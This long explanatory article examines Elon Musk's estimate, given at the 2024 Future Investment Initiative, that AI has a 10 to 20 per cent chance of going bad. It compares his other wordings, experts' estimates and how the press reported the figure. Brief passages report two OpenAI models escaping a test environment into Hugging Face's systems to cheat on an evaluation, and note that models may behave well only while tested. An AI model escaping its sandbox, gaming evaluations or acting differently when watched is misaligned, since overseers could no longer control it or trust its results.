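# Elon Musk's 10 to 20 per cent estimate that AI "goes bad", given at the 2024 Future Investment Initiative

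## What did Musk say in Riyadh?

On 29 October 2024 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, told an investors' conference in Riyadh that AI would most likely be great. But "there's some chance, which could be 10 to 20%, that it goes bad," he said, as quoted in New Atlas' *Elon Musk*, which gives timestamps for the talk. The remark took a few seconds of a 22-minute conversation, in which Musk also forecast that within a year or two AI would be able to do anything a human can, and that there would be at least 10 billion humanoid robots by 2040.

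Advanced AI will arrive only once, so nobody can work out the chance that it ends badly by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. An estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is therefore a degree of belief. People who argue about AI risk call such an estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom", where doom means a catastrophe for humanity caused by AI, often but not always extinction. According to Fortune, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humans once superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) exists. This is more specific than Musk's "goes bad", which could cover outcomes other than extinction.

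### The conference and its hosts

The Future Investment Initiative (FII) is a yearly gathering in Riyadh of financiers, company heads and government ministers, which journalists sometimes call "Davos in the Desert". It began in 2017. The FII Institute, which runs it, is a non-profit foundation with an investment arm. Its chairman, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, is also governor of the Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and chairman of the oil company Saudi Aramco. The eighth edition, FII8, had 8,000 registered attendees, more than 600 speakers and over $70 billion in announced agreements, according to FII Institute's *FII8 Executive Report* (2024). The institute's press release *The World's Visionary Leaders Address Humanity's Challenges* (2024) reports that the heads of BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and Citi spoke on the opening day and that the prime ministers of Egypt and Pakistan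 attended.

According to AGBI's *Leaders all agree* (2024), AI dominated the meeting as never before, and predictions about it grew both more hopeful and more dire. The hosts had their own reasons to emphasise AI, because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman wants Saudi Arabia to become a leading AI power.

Musk appeared by video link from the United States. His interviewer was Peter Diamandis, a board member of the FII Institute and founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions for technical feats. Diamandis also chaired a panel on AI that day, where Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that a single AI with expertise from every field could conceivably exist within about five years, and that nobody knew what would happen then. Anyone attending the AI sessions would not have found Musk's mixture of promise and alarm unusual.

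### What Musk had at stake

Musk had previously quarrelled with his hosts. In 2018 he wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla off the stock market and had "funding secured". No deal followed, and investors sued him for fraud. Musk testified that the Saudi fund had wanted to take Tesla private, and the lawsuit made public his text messages with Al-Rumayyan. Bloomberg (2024) quotes one of them, "I'm sorry, but we cannot work together", and the governor's answer, "It's up to you Elon". A jury cleared Musk in 2023. At FII8 Al-Rumayyan sat in the front row, which Bloomberg took as a sign that the two sides had made peace. They were still on good terms in May 2025, when Musk took part in a session with the Saudi communications minister at a Saudi-US investment forum in Riyadh, according to MCIT's *Elon Musk in Riyadh* (2025).

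Musk was describing the future of AI to an audience of investors while his own AI company, xAI, was looking for investment. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, had already raised $6 billion that year at a valuation of $24 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company was in talks over a new round that would value it at about $40 billion.

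The US presidential election was a week away. Musk had endorsed Donald Trump in July, appeared with him at a rally in Pennsylvania and held campaign events of his own. He told the Riyadh audience that he had been playing "a significant role in this election".

These interests push the estimate in different directions. A founder trying to raise money benefits from the prospect of powerful and mostly good AI, which is a reason to give a low number. He also benefits from a danger that his own company claims to address, which is a reason to give a number large enough to notice. These motives don't show that Musk shaded his estimate, but they are reasons not to treat it as a disinterested analyst's finding.

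### The talk in order

Diamandis and Musk began with the pace of progress. Musk said it was hard to quantify but that he felt comfortable with "10 times better per year". He did not say how he was measuring "better". He then predicted a 10,000-fold improvement in four years, which matches tenfold growth each year. He added that it might be 100,000-fold, which would take growth of nearly eighteen times a year. He gave the two figures together although they imply quite different rates, so they are better read as a prediction of enormous improvement than as measurements.

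Musk then said he expected AI to match any person at any task "possibly within the next year or two", which from October 2024 meant by late 2025 or late 2026. He guessed that AI would take about three more years to equal the abilities of all humans combined, and named 2028 or 2029. He hedged throughout, saying "possibly", "probably" and "I don't know".

Musk gave the risk figure about three minutes in. According to Phan (2024), in *Billionaire Elon Musk predicts the number of humanoid robots will outnumber humans*, Diamandis asked whether Musk still shared Hinton's "80/20" view of the danger. Musk described a cup that was "80% full, maybe 90%", which puts the risk between 10 per cent and the 20 per cent in the question, and he insisted that the chance of a bad outcome was not zero. He gave no calculation and did not list the ways in which things might go wrong. His answer may owe something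 to Diamandis's wording, since replies tend to move towards a number the interviewer has just supplied.

Published transcriptions differ slightly. Quiroz-Gutierrez has "this sub chance", probably a mishearing, where New Atlas has "some chance". The National's *'There is 20 per cent chance AI goes bad'* agrees with New Atlas on the words. All three give the same range. The organiser's summary, in the FII Institute report, differs most. It has Musk hoping that AI will be "80%-90% successful and safe to deploy", which turns a probability of a good outcome into a degree of success.

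Musk then separated two threats by when they would arrive, without comparing how bad they would be. AI was "a significant existential threat" and probably the most significant one in the near term. The longer-term threat was "global population collapse". On current birth rates, he said, South Korea would shrink to about a third of its present population and Europe to about half or much less. He added that even these figures assumed a sudden return to 2.1 births per woman, the rate that keeps a population steady. If the trend continued, he said, many countries would fall to 5 per cent of their current size or less within three generations.

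About nine minutes into the conversation, Musk said that computing and electric transport would both need a great deal of energy, and that in the long run almost all of it would come from the Sun. He used the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they harness, to describe humanity's progress. The first level is the whole power of a planet and the second is the whole power of a star. He doubted that humanity had passed 1 per cent of the first level.

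He also expected every country to have its own AI clusters, the large banks of processors that train and run AI models, and compared this to having electricity or an airline. This idea suited his hosts' ambitions. His company, xAI, had built such a cluster, Colossus, with 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days.

Nearly fourteen minutes in, Musk predicted that by 2040 there would probably be more humanoid robots than people, at least 10 billion of them, at a price of perhaps $20,000 to $25,000 for a machine "that could do anything". In New Atlas's transcription, he called 2040 "going on 25 years" away, though it was about 16 years off. He knew his reputation for missed dates and complained that the press reports when he is late but never when he is early. He gave the example of Tesla's Shanghai factory, which he said had taken 11 months instead of the expected year and a half.

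Musk also predicted that Tesla could deploy self-driving without human supervision in the United States as early as 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *Elon Musk predicts a future with billions of humanoid robots* (2024). He said all cars would eventually drive themselves, ten times more safely than people do.

In the last third of the talk, Musk described the good outcome. "Assuming we're on the good path of AI," he said, anyone would be able to have any goods and services they wanted, because producing one more of almost anything would cost very little. Near the end he turned to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, which he said would start limited production in 2025 and reach volume production in 2026. He estimated that Optimus would make Tesla a $25 trillion company, though he wondered aloud what money would mean by then. He said people would receive a "universal high income" instead of the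 universal basic income that others propose, which is a modest regular payment to everyone. This abundance depended on AI not going bad, so by Musk's own numbers it had at most an 80 to 90 per cent chance.

### The remedy: a "maximally truth-seeking" AI

Musk's one answer to the danger was a way of training AI. New Atlas omits the passage, but the FII Institute report places it between the risk figure and the remarks on energy, where the timestamps have a gap of about five minutes.

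Musk complained that developers train their models to be politically correct. He said models built in the San Francisco Bay Area, home to many of the leading AI companies, had "taken on the philosophy of the people around them", which he called "woke" and "nihilistic". His example, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Warns Saudis About Dangers Of "Woke, Nihilistic" AI Models*, was a model that had rated misgendering the television personality Caitlyn Jenner as more dangerous than nuclear war. He said models should instead be "maximally truth-seeking" and that he had founded xAI to build one.

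The comic example illustrates a serious argument. If training can teach a model to rank a social offence above the deaths of millions, a much more powerful system with the same ranking might act on it. A system that prioritises truth above all else should be harder to train into such a ranking.

Musk had used the phrase since xAI's launch. Fortune (2023) reports that he planned that July to make the company's models "maximally curious" as well as truth-seeking. He expected an AI focused on understanding the universe to be "pro-humanity" because he thought a universe with people in it was more interesting than one without them.

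The argument is weakest where it moves from true beliefs to good aims. An AI could have an accurate picture of the world, including what harms people, and still not mind harming them. Curiosity helps only a little, since a researcher may find an animal fascinating without putting its interests first. Musk himself seems to have wanted more than truth. In Arab News' *Elon Musk* (2024) he says that he created xAI to have an AI that "genuinely cares for humanity's best interests", and the FII Institute press release quotes him as calling for "AI that loves humanity". He doesn't explain in any of these accounts how to train a model to care about people.

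When he spoke to Diamandis again in January 2026, on the podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, Musk expanded his list to three things that matter: truth, curiosity and a sense of beauty. He said truth would keep AI "from going insane".

### Regulation

In Riyadh, Musk also strongly criticised government regulation while discussing Mars. He said SpaceX would send its first uncrewed Starships there in just over two years, and people two years later if those landed safely. He called over-regulation the biggest obstacle, saying it took longer to get a launch permit than to build a giant rocket. He said America and many other countries were suffering a "slow strangulation", and that without resistance almost any large project would eventually become illegal. He felt more optimistic about Mars under a Trump White House. He was speaking a week before the US presidential election, and his complaint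 about permits was also a campaign argument.

His examples were rockets and big projects, and he did not say that governments should leave AI alone. But in 2023 he had signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development and said such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". That November, in the week of an international AI safety summit in Britain, he acknowledged that regulation would annoy developers but said "having a referee is a good thing" (Taylor, 2023). New Atlas, NDTV and The National do not report him making a similar call for regulation in Riyadh. In that talk he called AI probably the most significant near-term threat and proposed one of his own company's products as protection.

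Masayoshi Son, who heads the Japanese investment group SoftBank, argued for regulation the same day. He predicted that superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than a human brain would arrive in 2035, and said that without regulation "it could be super dangerous". But he also called $9 trillion of cumulative spending on AI reasonable and perhaps too small, and said he was saving his funds for "the next big move".

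## What does a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI "goes bad" mean?

In Riyadh, Musk gave a probability that AI "goes bad" without saying exactly what that meant. Such an AI might kill everyone, take control from people but leave them alive, or do something milder, such as put most people out of work. Musk set no time limit and didn't say whether he was assuming that developers would work hard on safety. He also didn't explain how he reached the estimate, so readers can't infer these details from his reasoning.

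Two people can give the same probability and still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Suppose Anna says there is a 15 per cent chance that AI drives humanity extinct within ten years, and Ben says there is a 15 per cent chance that AI does any serious harm this century, including a single accident that kills a thousand people. Spread evenly over the years, Anna's figure is about 1.6 per cent a year and Ben's is about 0.2 per cent. Ben could also think extinction practically impossible. Anna must think Ben's figure is too low, because the chance of serious harm this century includes her 15 per cent chance of extinction plus the chance of lesser harms.

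The meaning of the estimate also depends on how much safety work it assumes. If it is the risk that remains after developers have done all they can to make AI safe, the only way to lower it is to build less AI, or to build it more slowly. If it is the risk if developers carry on as they do now, better safety work could lower it. Musk seems to mean the second, since he has talked of trying to "minimize the probability of the bad outcome", but he hasn't said how far the risk could fall.

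### His own wordings since March 2024

Musk had given the same range seven months before the Riyadh talk. In March 2024, at the Abundance Summit, a conference that Diamandis runs, he said there was some chance that AI would end humanity. He said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that it was about 10 or 20 per cent, "or something like that". Musk had therefore already accepted Hinton's number when Diamandis brought up Hinton's "80/20" view in Riyadh. The March estimate was explicitly about the end of humanity, while the October one was about AI that "goes bad", and nothing in the talk shows whether Musk meant to include a wider set of outcomes.

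On BBC radio in December 2024, Hinton said that his range covered human extinction within thirty years. Earlier that year, in a question session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, he said that his own impression of the risk was above 50 per cent. He lowered this to 10 to 20 per cent to allow for the opinions of people he knew who worried less. Both statements came after the Abundance Summit, so they are only indirect evidence of what Musk was agreeing with. But if the range was already a compromise between Hinton's view and other people's, Musk's agreement with it is weak evidence that he judged the risk separately.

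In February 2025 Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the chance of a good outcome was 80 per cent, with "Only 20% chance of annihilation", according to Sportskeeda. The quotation appears to be genuine. He added that the future was "either going to be super awesome or super bad". His example of a bad outcome was an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" that executes people for misgendering someone. Most of humanity could survive such a murderous tyranny, so even in this conversation he was not thinking only of annihilation.

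A month later the Republican senator Ted Cruz asked Musk on the podcast *Verdict* how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". In Singju Post's transcript, Musk answered "Likely, maybe 10%" and, when asked for a time frame, "Actually 10 years". Both replies look garbled. Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on 'The View' and Said Elon Musk Told Him* has "20% likely. Maybe 10%", within five to 10 years. The site is careless elsewhere, crediting Musk with Cruz's joke about preferring American killer robots. But its version of the answer is more believable, because Musk went straight on to say that the glass was "80 to 90% full", according to the automatic transcript in PolitiQuote's *Ted Cruz*.

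This exchange is the closest Musk has come to a complete claim. It has an event, a probability range and a time limit, which falls somewhere between March 2030 and March 2035. But Cruz described the event, and Musk accepted his wording during a quick, jokey conversation.

Musk was vaguer in July 2025, when he launched xAI's Grok 4 model. He said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). At an event called X Takeover the same year, according to PolitiQuote, he put the chance of an "awesome" future at 80 or perhaps 90 per cent. He described the other 10 per cent as both "maybe not awesome" and a "situation like Terminator", which are very different outcomes.

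In nearly all these versions, the good and bad shares add up to 100 per cent. Musk described the good outcome to Cruz as "extreme prosperity for all". If that has an 80 to 90 per cent chance and annihilation has the rest, no probability is left for futures in between, such as one where AI makes a few countries rich and destabilises others, or one where it disappoints. Musk may believe that there are no outcomes in between, as he suggested to Rogan. More likely, he starts from a strong feeling that things will go well and calls the remaining 10 to 20 per cent "bad", in which case he has never estimated the chance of extinction separately.

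Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, pressed him on the figure in July 2026, in *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*. She reminded him of what he had told Cruz, said he now seemed very relaxed, and asked if he had changed his view. Musk said the risk from AI and robots was still "not zero", but his "philosophical conclusion" was to look on the bright side. She asked again whether he still thought there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance that killer robots would mean the end of humanity. He replied that in the long run we are all dead, and talked about the heat death of the universe, the cold, featureless state in which physicists expect it to end. Since the destination was terrible, he said, "it really is all about the journey".

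That neither confirms nor withdraws the figure. A summary attached to an abridged transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), says Musk maintains the 10 to 20 per cent estimate, but only Minton Beddoes mentions the number in the exchange itself.

Musk doesn't count loss of human control as AI going bad, because he expects it to happen and expects things to turn out well anyway. When Minton Beddoes asked in the interview whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years' time, he thought it unlikely that they would be. If AI surpasses people by more than people surpass chimpanzees, he said, it is hard to imagine the chimpanzees in charge. Yet he still called "amazing abundance" the most likely outcome. Many people who study AI risk would call a permanent loss of control a catastrophe even if nobody died. By that definition, Musk's p(doom) is well above 20 per cent.

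Cruz repeated Musk's 10 to 20 per cent estimate on *The View* on 9 September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) dates the podcast to January, but Cruz was recalling the conversation of March 2025, so the estimate was not new. Later that month Musk gave a new one to China Media Group, the Chinese state broadcaster. According to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026), he put the favourable scenario at about 90 per cent and the negative one at 10. He said that even a 10 per cent risk deserved close attention and that no country could control the technology alone. Ten per cent is the bottom of his usual range, but he had also said "maybe 10%" to Cruz, so the new figure is weak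 evidence that he has become more hopeful.

In a podcast interview released by *Tablet* magazine on 1 December 2026, Musk described the danger but gave no numerical probability. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026), he described a superintelligence that gets out of control and destroys all or nearly all of humanity, and said the possibility is not zero. A Russian report, Коммерсантъ's *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026), says he named uncontrolled AI, natural disaster and world war as threats to civilisation. This is among his most precise descriptions of the event, but it comes with his least precise probability, since "not zero" could mean 20 per cent or one in a million.

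Taken together, his wordings suggest that he mainly fears extinction or something close to it, though they leave room for other bad outcomes. They don't establish a time limit for the Riyadh figure. He gave Cruz one five months later, but nothing shows that he had it in mind in October 2024.

### Other people's estimates

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next ten years at more than 10 per cent. Life.ru reports that he sees the main threat in a future superintelligence that improves itself, not in today's systems. His estimate specifies an event, a time limit and a rough mechanism, so it will be clear by late 2036 whether the event has happened, though humanity's survival wouldn't prove the estimate wrong. Musk's answer to Cruz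 is close to Hubinger's estimate in event, period and size, but his Riyadh figure can't be compared with it.

When asked about the odds in August 2026, a Google DeepMind executive called them "not zero", the same words Musk had used a month earlier. Someone who says this rejects only the claim that AI is completely safe, which hardly anyone in the field makes.

An older survey shows how much the wording of the question can matter. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked different groups slightly different questions about catastrophe. The first group's median estimate was 5 per cent for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The second group's median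 was 10 per cent for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same result. A third group answered the first question with a limit of 100 years, and its median was also 5 per cent.

These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe and so can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Naming a mechanism apparently made the outcome easier to picture and doubled the median. Adding a time limit, which should lower an estimate or leave it unchanged, did not change it. If the wording of a written questionnaire can change specialists' estimates by a factor of two, the difference between Musk's 10 and 20 per cent doesn't mean much, and neither does the difference between his range and their estimates. The survey also covers disempowerment, which Musk seems to leave out of "bad", so even matching numbers would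 not have shown that he and the specialists agreed.

### Building what he says may destroy us

Musk gave the Riyadh figure while xAI was raising money, and Quiroz-Gutierrez opened his report with that contrast. If Musk believes his own figure, why is he adding to the danger?

In Riyadh, Musk answered that xAI exists to make an AI that serves humanity, using the truth-seeking training he recommends. This meets the charge only if xAI's models are safer than the ones people would otherwise use, and its record so far gives little support for that. The day before the Grok 4 launch in July 2025, the company's chatbot attacked Jews and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler" on Musk's social network, X. xAI deleted posts and promised to block hate speech. Hetzner judged that Musk had put speed ahead of safety in his hurry to overtake OpenAI, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast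 With Elon Musk*, writes of "safety, or the lack thereof, at xAI". An offensive chatbot is far less serious than extinction, but the episode shows that xAI could not yet reliably make a model behave as it wished, which Musk's answer requires it to do.

By July 2026 he was relying on a different argument. He told The Economist that he could see no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots, and that "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't." He played down the 2023 letter calling for a pause, saying he had been "one of many signatures". He said he had stayed out of AI for a long time, then helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which had a near-monopoly at the time. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, which he now considered the leader. "It seems like my actions have really accelerated AI," he said, adding that he had not intended this and that one could be sad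 about it or join in.

He made the case more fully in October to his biographer, Walter Isaacson. In the edited Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk says he has never denied the existential risk, but that no individual can halt a worldwide race. He says the choice is between watching and taking part, and that a participant may at least have some means of correcting the models' course.

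Someone who thinks a dangerous technology is coming whatever he does can reasonably try to help shape it. But Musk has tried this before. In the *Tablet* interview, as translated in AGI 2050's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he recalls falling out with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans over machines. He backed OpenAI so that at least one important AI organisation would care about humanity's future, and he founded xAI for much the same reason. By his own account, OpenAI sped up the race it was meant to make safer, and he hasn't explained why xAI should turn out differently.

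He also undercut the argument from inevitability while making it. "Even if there was a stop button," he told Minton Beddoes, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance for all. If he wouldn't stop AI even if he could, inevitability isn't his only reason for building it. He is accepting the risk for the sake of the reward. That may be defensible, but it is a different defence, and it needs an argument that a 10 to 20 per cent chance of disaster is a risk worth taking on everyone's behalf.

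Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he would go into one of his own rockets if he thought it had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of blowing up and killing him. "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it," he said. He may have meant that he would board, or he may just have been granting the point before moving past it. The second reading fits the rest of the sentence better, since anybody can decline to board a rocket. On either reading, Musk avoids the difficulty that a passenger chooses the risk for himself, whereas nearly all the people who would die in an AI catastrophe have had no say. A passenger could also reasonably say that he can't do anything about the risk, but Musk runs one of the companies building AI.

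His most practical reply was to propose that the leading companies hold a call about safety every week or two and let rivals test each new frontier model (one more capable than anything already available) for a week or two before its release. The developer would give rivals access through an interface without handing over the model. Competitors have the technical knowledge that officials lack and a strong incentive to point out one another's faults. If a company ignored a serious danger, the others would alert the government, which could limit the release. He wanted Chinese companies included and thought the system should start "immediately". He compared it to the Motion Picture Association, the industry body that rates films in America. He cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a precedent, saying that Amazon, rather than an official, had spotted the cybersecurity risk and called the White House.

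Unlike his other replies, this one would do something about the risk, and it partly answers the charge. But the incentives are more mixed than he suggests, because a rival also gains from exaggerating a fault to delay a competitor, and all the companies gain from keeping quiet about a weakness they share. A week of tests also reveals less about an AI model than a censor can learn about a film by watching it, because the model may behave well during the tests and badly afterwards.

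A check just before release also comes too late for accidents inside a lab. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that OpenAI disclosed such an accident in the same week, after Musk had recorded his interview. Two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already cooperated more loosely through the Frontier Model Forum, of which xAI was not a member. They share information about threats and vulnerabilities through it, but not unreleased models.

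## How did news outlets report the figure?

News reports of the Riyadh talk could leave readers with very different impressions of Musk's view of AI. Some journalists built a story around the risk figure, which he spent only a few seconds on, and others left it out. New Atlas published the fullest quotations, so its report is the best one to check the others against.

### What led the stories

Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline in Fortune gave the full range and set it against the billions Musk was raising for xAI. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, also put the risk in its headline, above a story about the need to regulate AI. The Greek news site Protothema, in *Shocking statement from Musk*, and the cryptocurrency site CoinGape, in Mugendi's *Elon Musk Warns AI May Go Rogue, Here’s Why* (2024), put the risk in their headlines too. Mugendi's article also covered Bitcoin miners and Dogecoin.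 The Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn combined the risk with the robots in *Elon Musk appeared at "Desert Davos" warning about AI turning bad* (2024).

The big news agencies focused on other subjects. Reuters ran a single sentence on the 10 billion humanoid robots and their price. The French agency AFP led with Musk's attack on "woke" and "nihilistic" AI models and his support for Trump. NDTV in India carried AFP's story at length, and Business Recorder in Pakistan carried a shorter version that stops before Musk's remarks about the election. Neither version includes the risk figure, because AFP left it out.

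Bloomberg's short report mentions "threats from" AI but gives no number. It treats the appearance as a sign that Musk had made peace with the Saudis, and it wrongly says he spoke on a Thursday instead of a Tuesday. New Atlas's headline is about Mars and the date when AI would overtake humanity's combined output, and the article mentions the risk only in the body.

Most of this is ordinary news selection. Bloomberg's financial readers care about a sovereign wealth fund's reconciliation with Musk, and a robot forecast with a date and a price fits easily into one sentence. Musk had also given the same risk range in March, so an editor who knew that had a good reason to lead with something else.

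AFP's story is harder to defend than the Reuters item, which told readers nothing about Musk's view of AI risk. AFP reported that Musk was optimistic about the technology but warned about the politics built into American models. That reads as a summary of his whole attitude, but it leaves out that he had just called AI "a significant existential threat". Every quotation in the story may be accurate, but it would have given readers the false impression that his worry was political bias.

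Quiroz-Gutierrez was fair to contrast the warning with the fundraising, because both were real and they are in tension. But he left out Musk's stated reason for founding xAI, to build a truth-seeking AI, which readers needed to judge the contrast. Wallstreetcn included that reason and added its own view that Musk seemed mostly to be criticising models made by people in Silicon Valley who didn't share his politics.

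The table lists the reports alongside the organisers' own summary. Many other outlets covered the talk, so the table can't show how common each treatment was.

| Outlet | What led | Does the 10 to 20 per cent figure appear? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiroz-Gutierrez (Fortune) | The risk, against xAI's fundraising | Yes | "sub chance" for "some chance"; "this year" for "per year"; adds "rogue AI" |
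| The National | The risk | Yes | Headline has only 20 per cent; ties a complaint about rocket permits to AI regulation |
| AGBI | A 90 per cent chance of good | Yes, further down | Opening has only the most favourable number |
| New Atlas | Mars, and AI overtaking humanity | Yes | Headline has 2028 where Musk said 2028 or 2029 |
| Reuters | 10 billion robots | No | Nothing of substance |
| NDTV (AFP) | "Woke" AI and Trump | No | Presents politics as his worry about AI |
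| Business Recorder (AFP, shortened) | "Woke" AI and Trump | No | As above, without his remarks on the election |
| Bloomberg | Mended Saudi relations | No | Wrong day of the week |
| Wallstreetcn | AI turning bad, and robots | Yes | Adds "by the end of this decade" |
| Protothema | The risk | Yes | Adds the planet and "wiping out" humanity; 10,000 robots for 10 billion |
| Mugendi (CoinGape) | AI going "rogue" | Yes | Adds "rogue" and "dangerous"; runs two quotations together; 10,000 robots for 10 billion |
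| FII Institute (organisers) | Musk "bullish" on AI | No, only 80 to 90 per cent | Turns an estimate into a hope |

### Which end of the range

The National's headline was "There is 20 per cent chance AI goes bad", in quotation marks, though Musk didn't say that sentence. He gave a range and introduced it with "could be", and the headline has only the upper end, without the hedge. AGBI, a business news site covering the Gulf, used the lower end. Its story opens by saying Musk believes AI has a 90 per cent chance of being good for humanity, which leaves a 10 per cent chance that it won't be. The risk in The National's headline is therefore twice the risk implied by AGBI's first sentence, although both figures fit the range Musk gave.

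Both outlets print the full range further down, so the single figure misleads only readers who stop early. Headline writers prefer one number to two and tend to pick the more striking one. New Atlas did the same with a date, shortening Musk's "2029, 28, something like that" to 2028. The National's version is worse because it puts an editor's abridgement in quotation marks, as if it were Musk's own words.

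Descriptions of the number also varied. Quiroz-Gutierrez called it "a pretty good chance the technology backfires". A 10 to 20 per cent chance is large when the event may be the end of humanity, but in everyday English "a pretty good chance" usually means something closer to even odds. His misheard "sub chance" does less harm because it has no obvious meaning that could mislead anyone. He also has Musk expecting AI to get ten times better "this year", where Musk said "per year". This error matters more because it turns a forecast of compounding growth into one of a single jump.

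The 80 to 90 per cent chance of a good outcome is Musk's 10 to 20 per cent estimate stated the other way round, but Protothema and Mugendi both report it as a hopeful addition to the warning. Protothema also writes that Musk suggested there is "now" such a chance, as if the odds had improved. Musk encouraged the mistake by giving both versions himself.

The FII Institute, which organised the event, changed the figure the most. Its summary omits the 10 to 20 per cent and presents the remaining 80 to 90 per cent as a degree of success that Musk "hopes" for, rather than a probability. A person can hope for a 90 per cent chance of success while expecting much less, so the summary does not tell readers how likely Musk thought a bad outcome was. Readers could work out the 10 to 20 per cent by subtraction only if they guessed that the hope was really a probability.

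The institute had no news deadline, and its page on the talk links to the recording. It exists to bring investors together, so it had an interest in a cheerful account. But it kept other alarming material in the document, including Eric Schmidt's warning and a forecast of mass unemployment on nearby pages. Careless paraphrase explains the change at least as well as a wish to reassure investors.

### Words that Musk's answer does not contain

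Wallstreetcn's English text attached a time limit to the estimate, giving a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI becomes harmful "by the end of this decade", which it describes as close to 2030. The time limit changes the claim a great deal, because people could check in 2030 whether AI had become harmful, and the risk would be roughly 2 to 4 per cent a year if spread evenly over the five or six years that remained.

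Musk's answer in New Atlas has no date, but the site doesn't print Diamandis's question, which may have mentioned the end of the decade. The date could also have come from Musk's prediction in March, mentioned in Wallstreetcn's article, that AI might be as capable as 8 billion humans by 2030. A reporter comparing the two talks could easily have attached that date to the risk estimate. The English version of the article is also unreliable on details, since it values xAI at $400 billion in one place and $40 billion in another. Tenfold errors of this kind are common in translation from Chinese, which counts large sums in units of 100 million. The time limit may still be correct, but it is too weakly supported to treat as part of Musk's claim.

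Protothema described a worse and more specific outcome than "goes bad". It reported that AI might develop in an "extremely negative direction (for the planet)" and that Musk warned in Riyadh that it could end up "wiping out" humanity. The claim about humanity has some basis in his March estimate, which the article presents him as repeating, but a careful report would have kept the two statements separate. The mention of the planet has no such basis, because an AI could kill every human being and leave the Earth much as it was.

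Protothema's account of Musk's history is more misleading than either addition. It says he had defended the safety of AI "until now", which would make the Riyadh figure a dramatic change of mind. But he had signed the letter calling for a pause in AI development the year before, and the article contradicts its own claim by mentioning his earlier warnings.

Mugendi wrote that AI might "go rogue", which usually means that an AI system escapes human control and acts against people's wishes. Quiroz-Gutierrez also referred to "a rogue AI" and suggested that rapid progress could raise the risk. Both specified how AI might go bad, which Musk had not done. Their reading is natural, given that he called AI an existential threat, but "goes bad" could also cover people using an AI under their control to do terrible things. Mugendi also put "dangerous" in quotation marks, though the word doesn't appear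 in the transcribed answer.

He also joined two remarks that Musk made about a minute apart into one continuous quotation and reversed their order. Musk first predicted that AI would soon do anything a human can, and later called it an existential threat. In the reversed order, the prediction sounds like Musk's reason for the warning. Musk may think that, but he didn't make the argument in those words.

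Mugendi and Protothema also both misreport Musk's prediction for 2040 as about 10,000 humanoid robots, a million times fewer than he said. Two reporters listening to the talk are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, so one probably copied the other or both used the same faulty source. Their agreement on other points is therefore little extra evidence of what Musk said.

### How a complaint about rockets became a view on AI

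The National follows Masayoshi Son's case for regulating AI with "But Mr Musk argued that excessive regulation was stifling growth", which makes Musk appear to be answering Son and opposing AI regulation. According to the timestamps in New Atlas, Musk made the complaint while discussing Mars, more than thirteen minutes after he gave the risk figure.

CoinGape misreported the same passage in another way. Musk's optimism about a Trump White House concerned Mars. AFP's version, as NDTV published it, omits Mars and says only that he feels "more optimistic". Mugendi wrote that Musk was more optimistic about the future of AI. If Mugendi worked from a quotation like AFP's, he may have filled the gap with the main subject of his article. His readers would have believed that Musk expected the election result to make AI turn out better, which is a much stronger political claim than a complaint about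 launch permits.

### Jeffrey Sachs's reply

Jeffrey Sachs, a development economist at Columbia University, gave the most substantial response to Musk at the conference. AGBI quotes him as saying that "If Elon Musk is right", wages will plummet for most people. He said Musk, worth $280 billion that morning, would be worth trillions while most other people would be worth very little, and that the social consequences would be "very complicated". Sachs added that economic advances were not reaching 74 countries with half the world's population.

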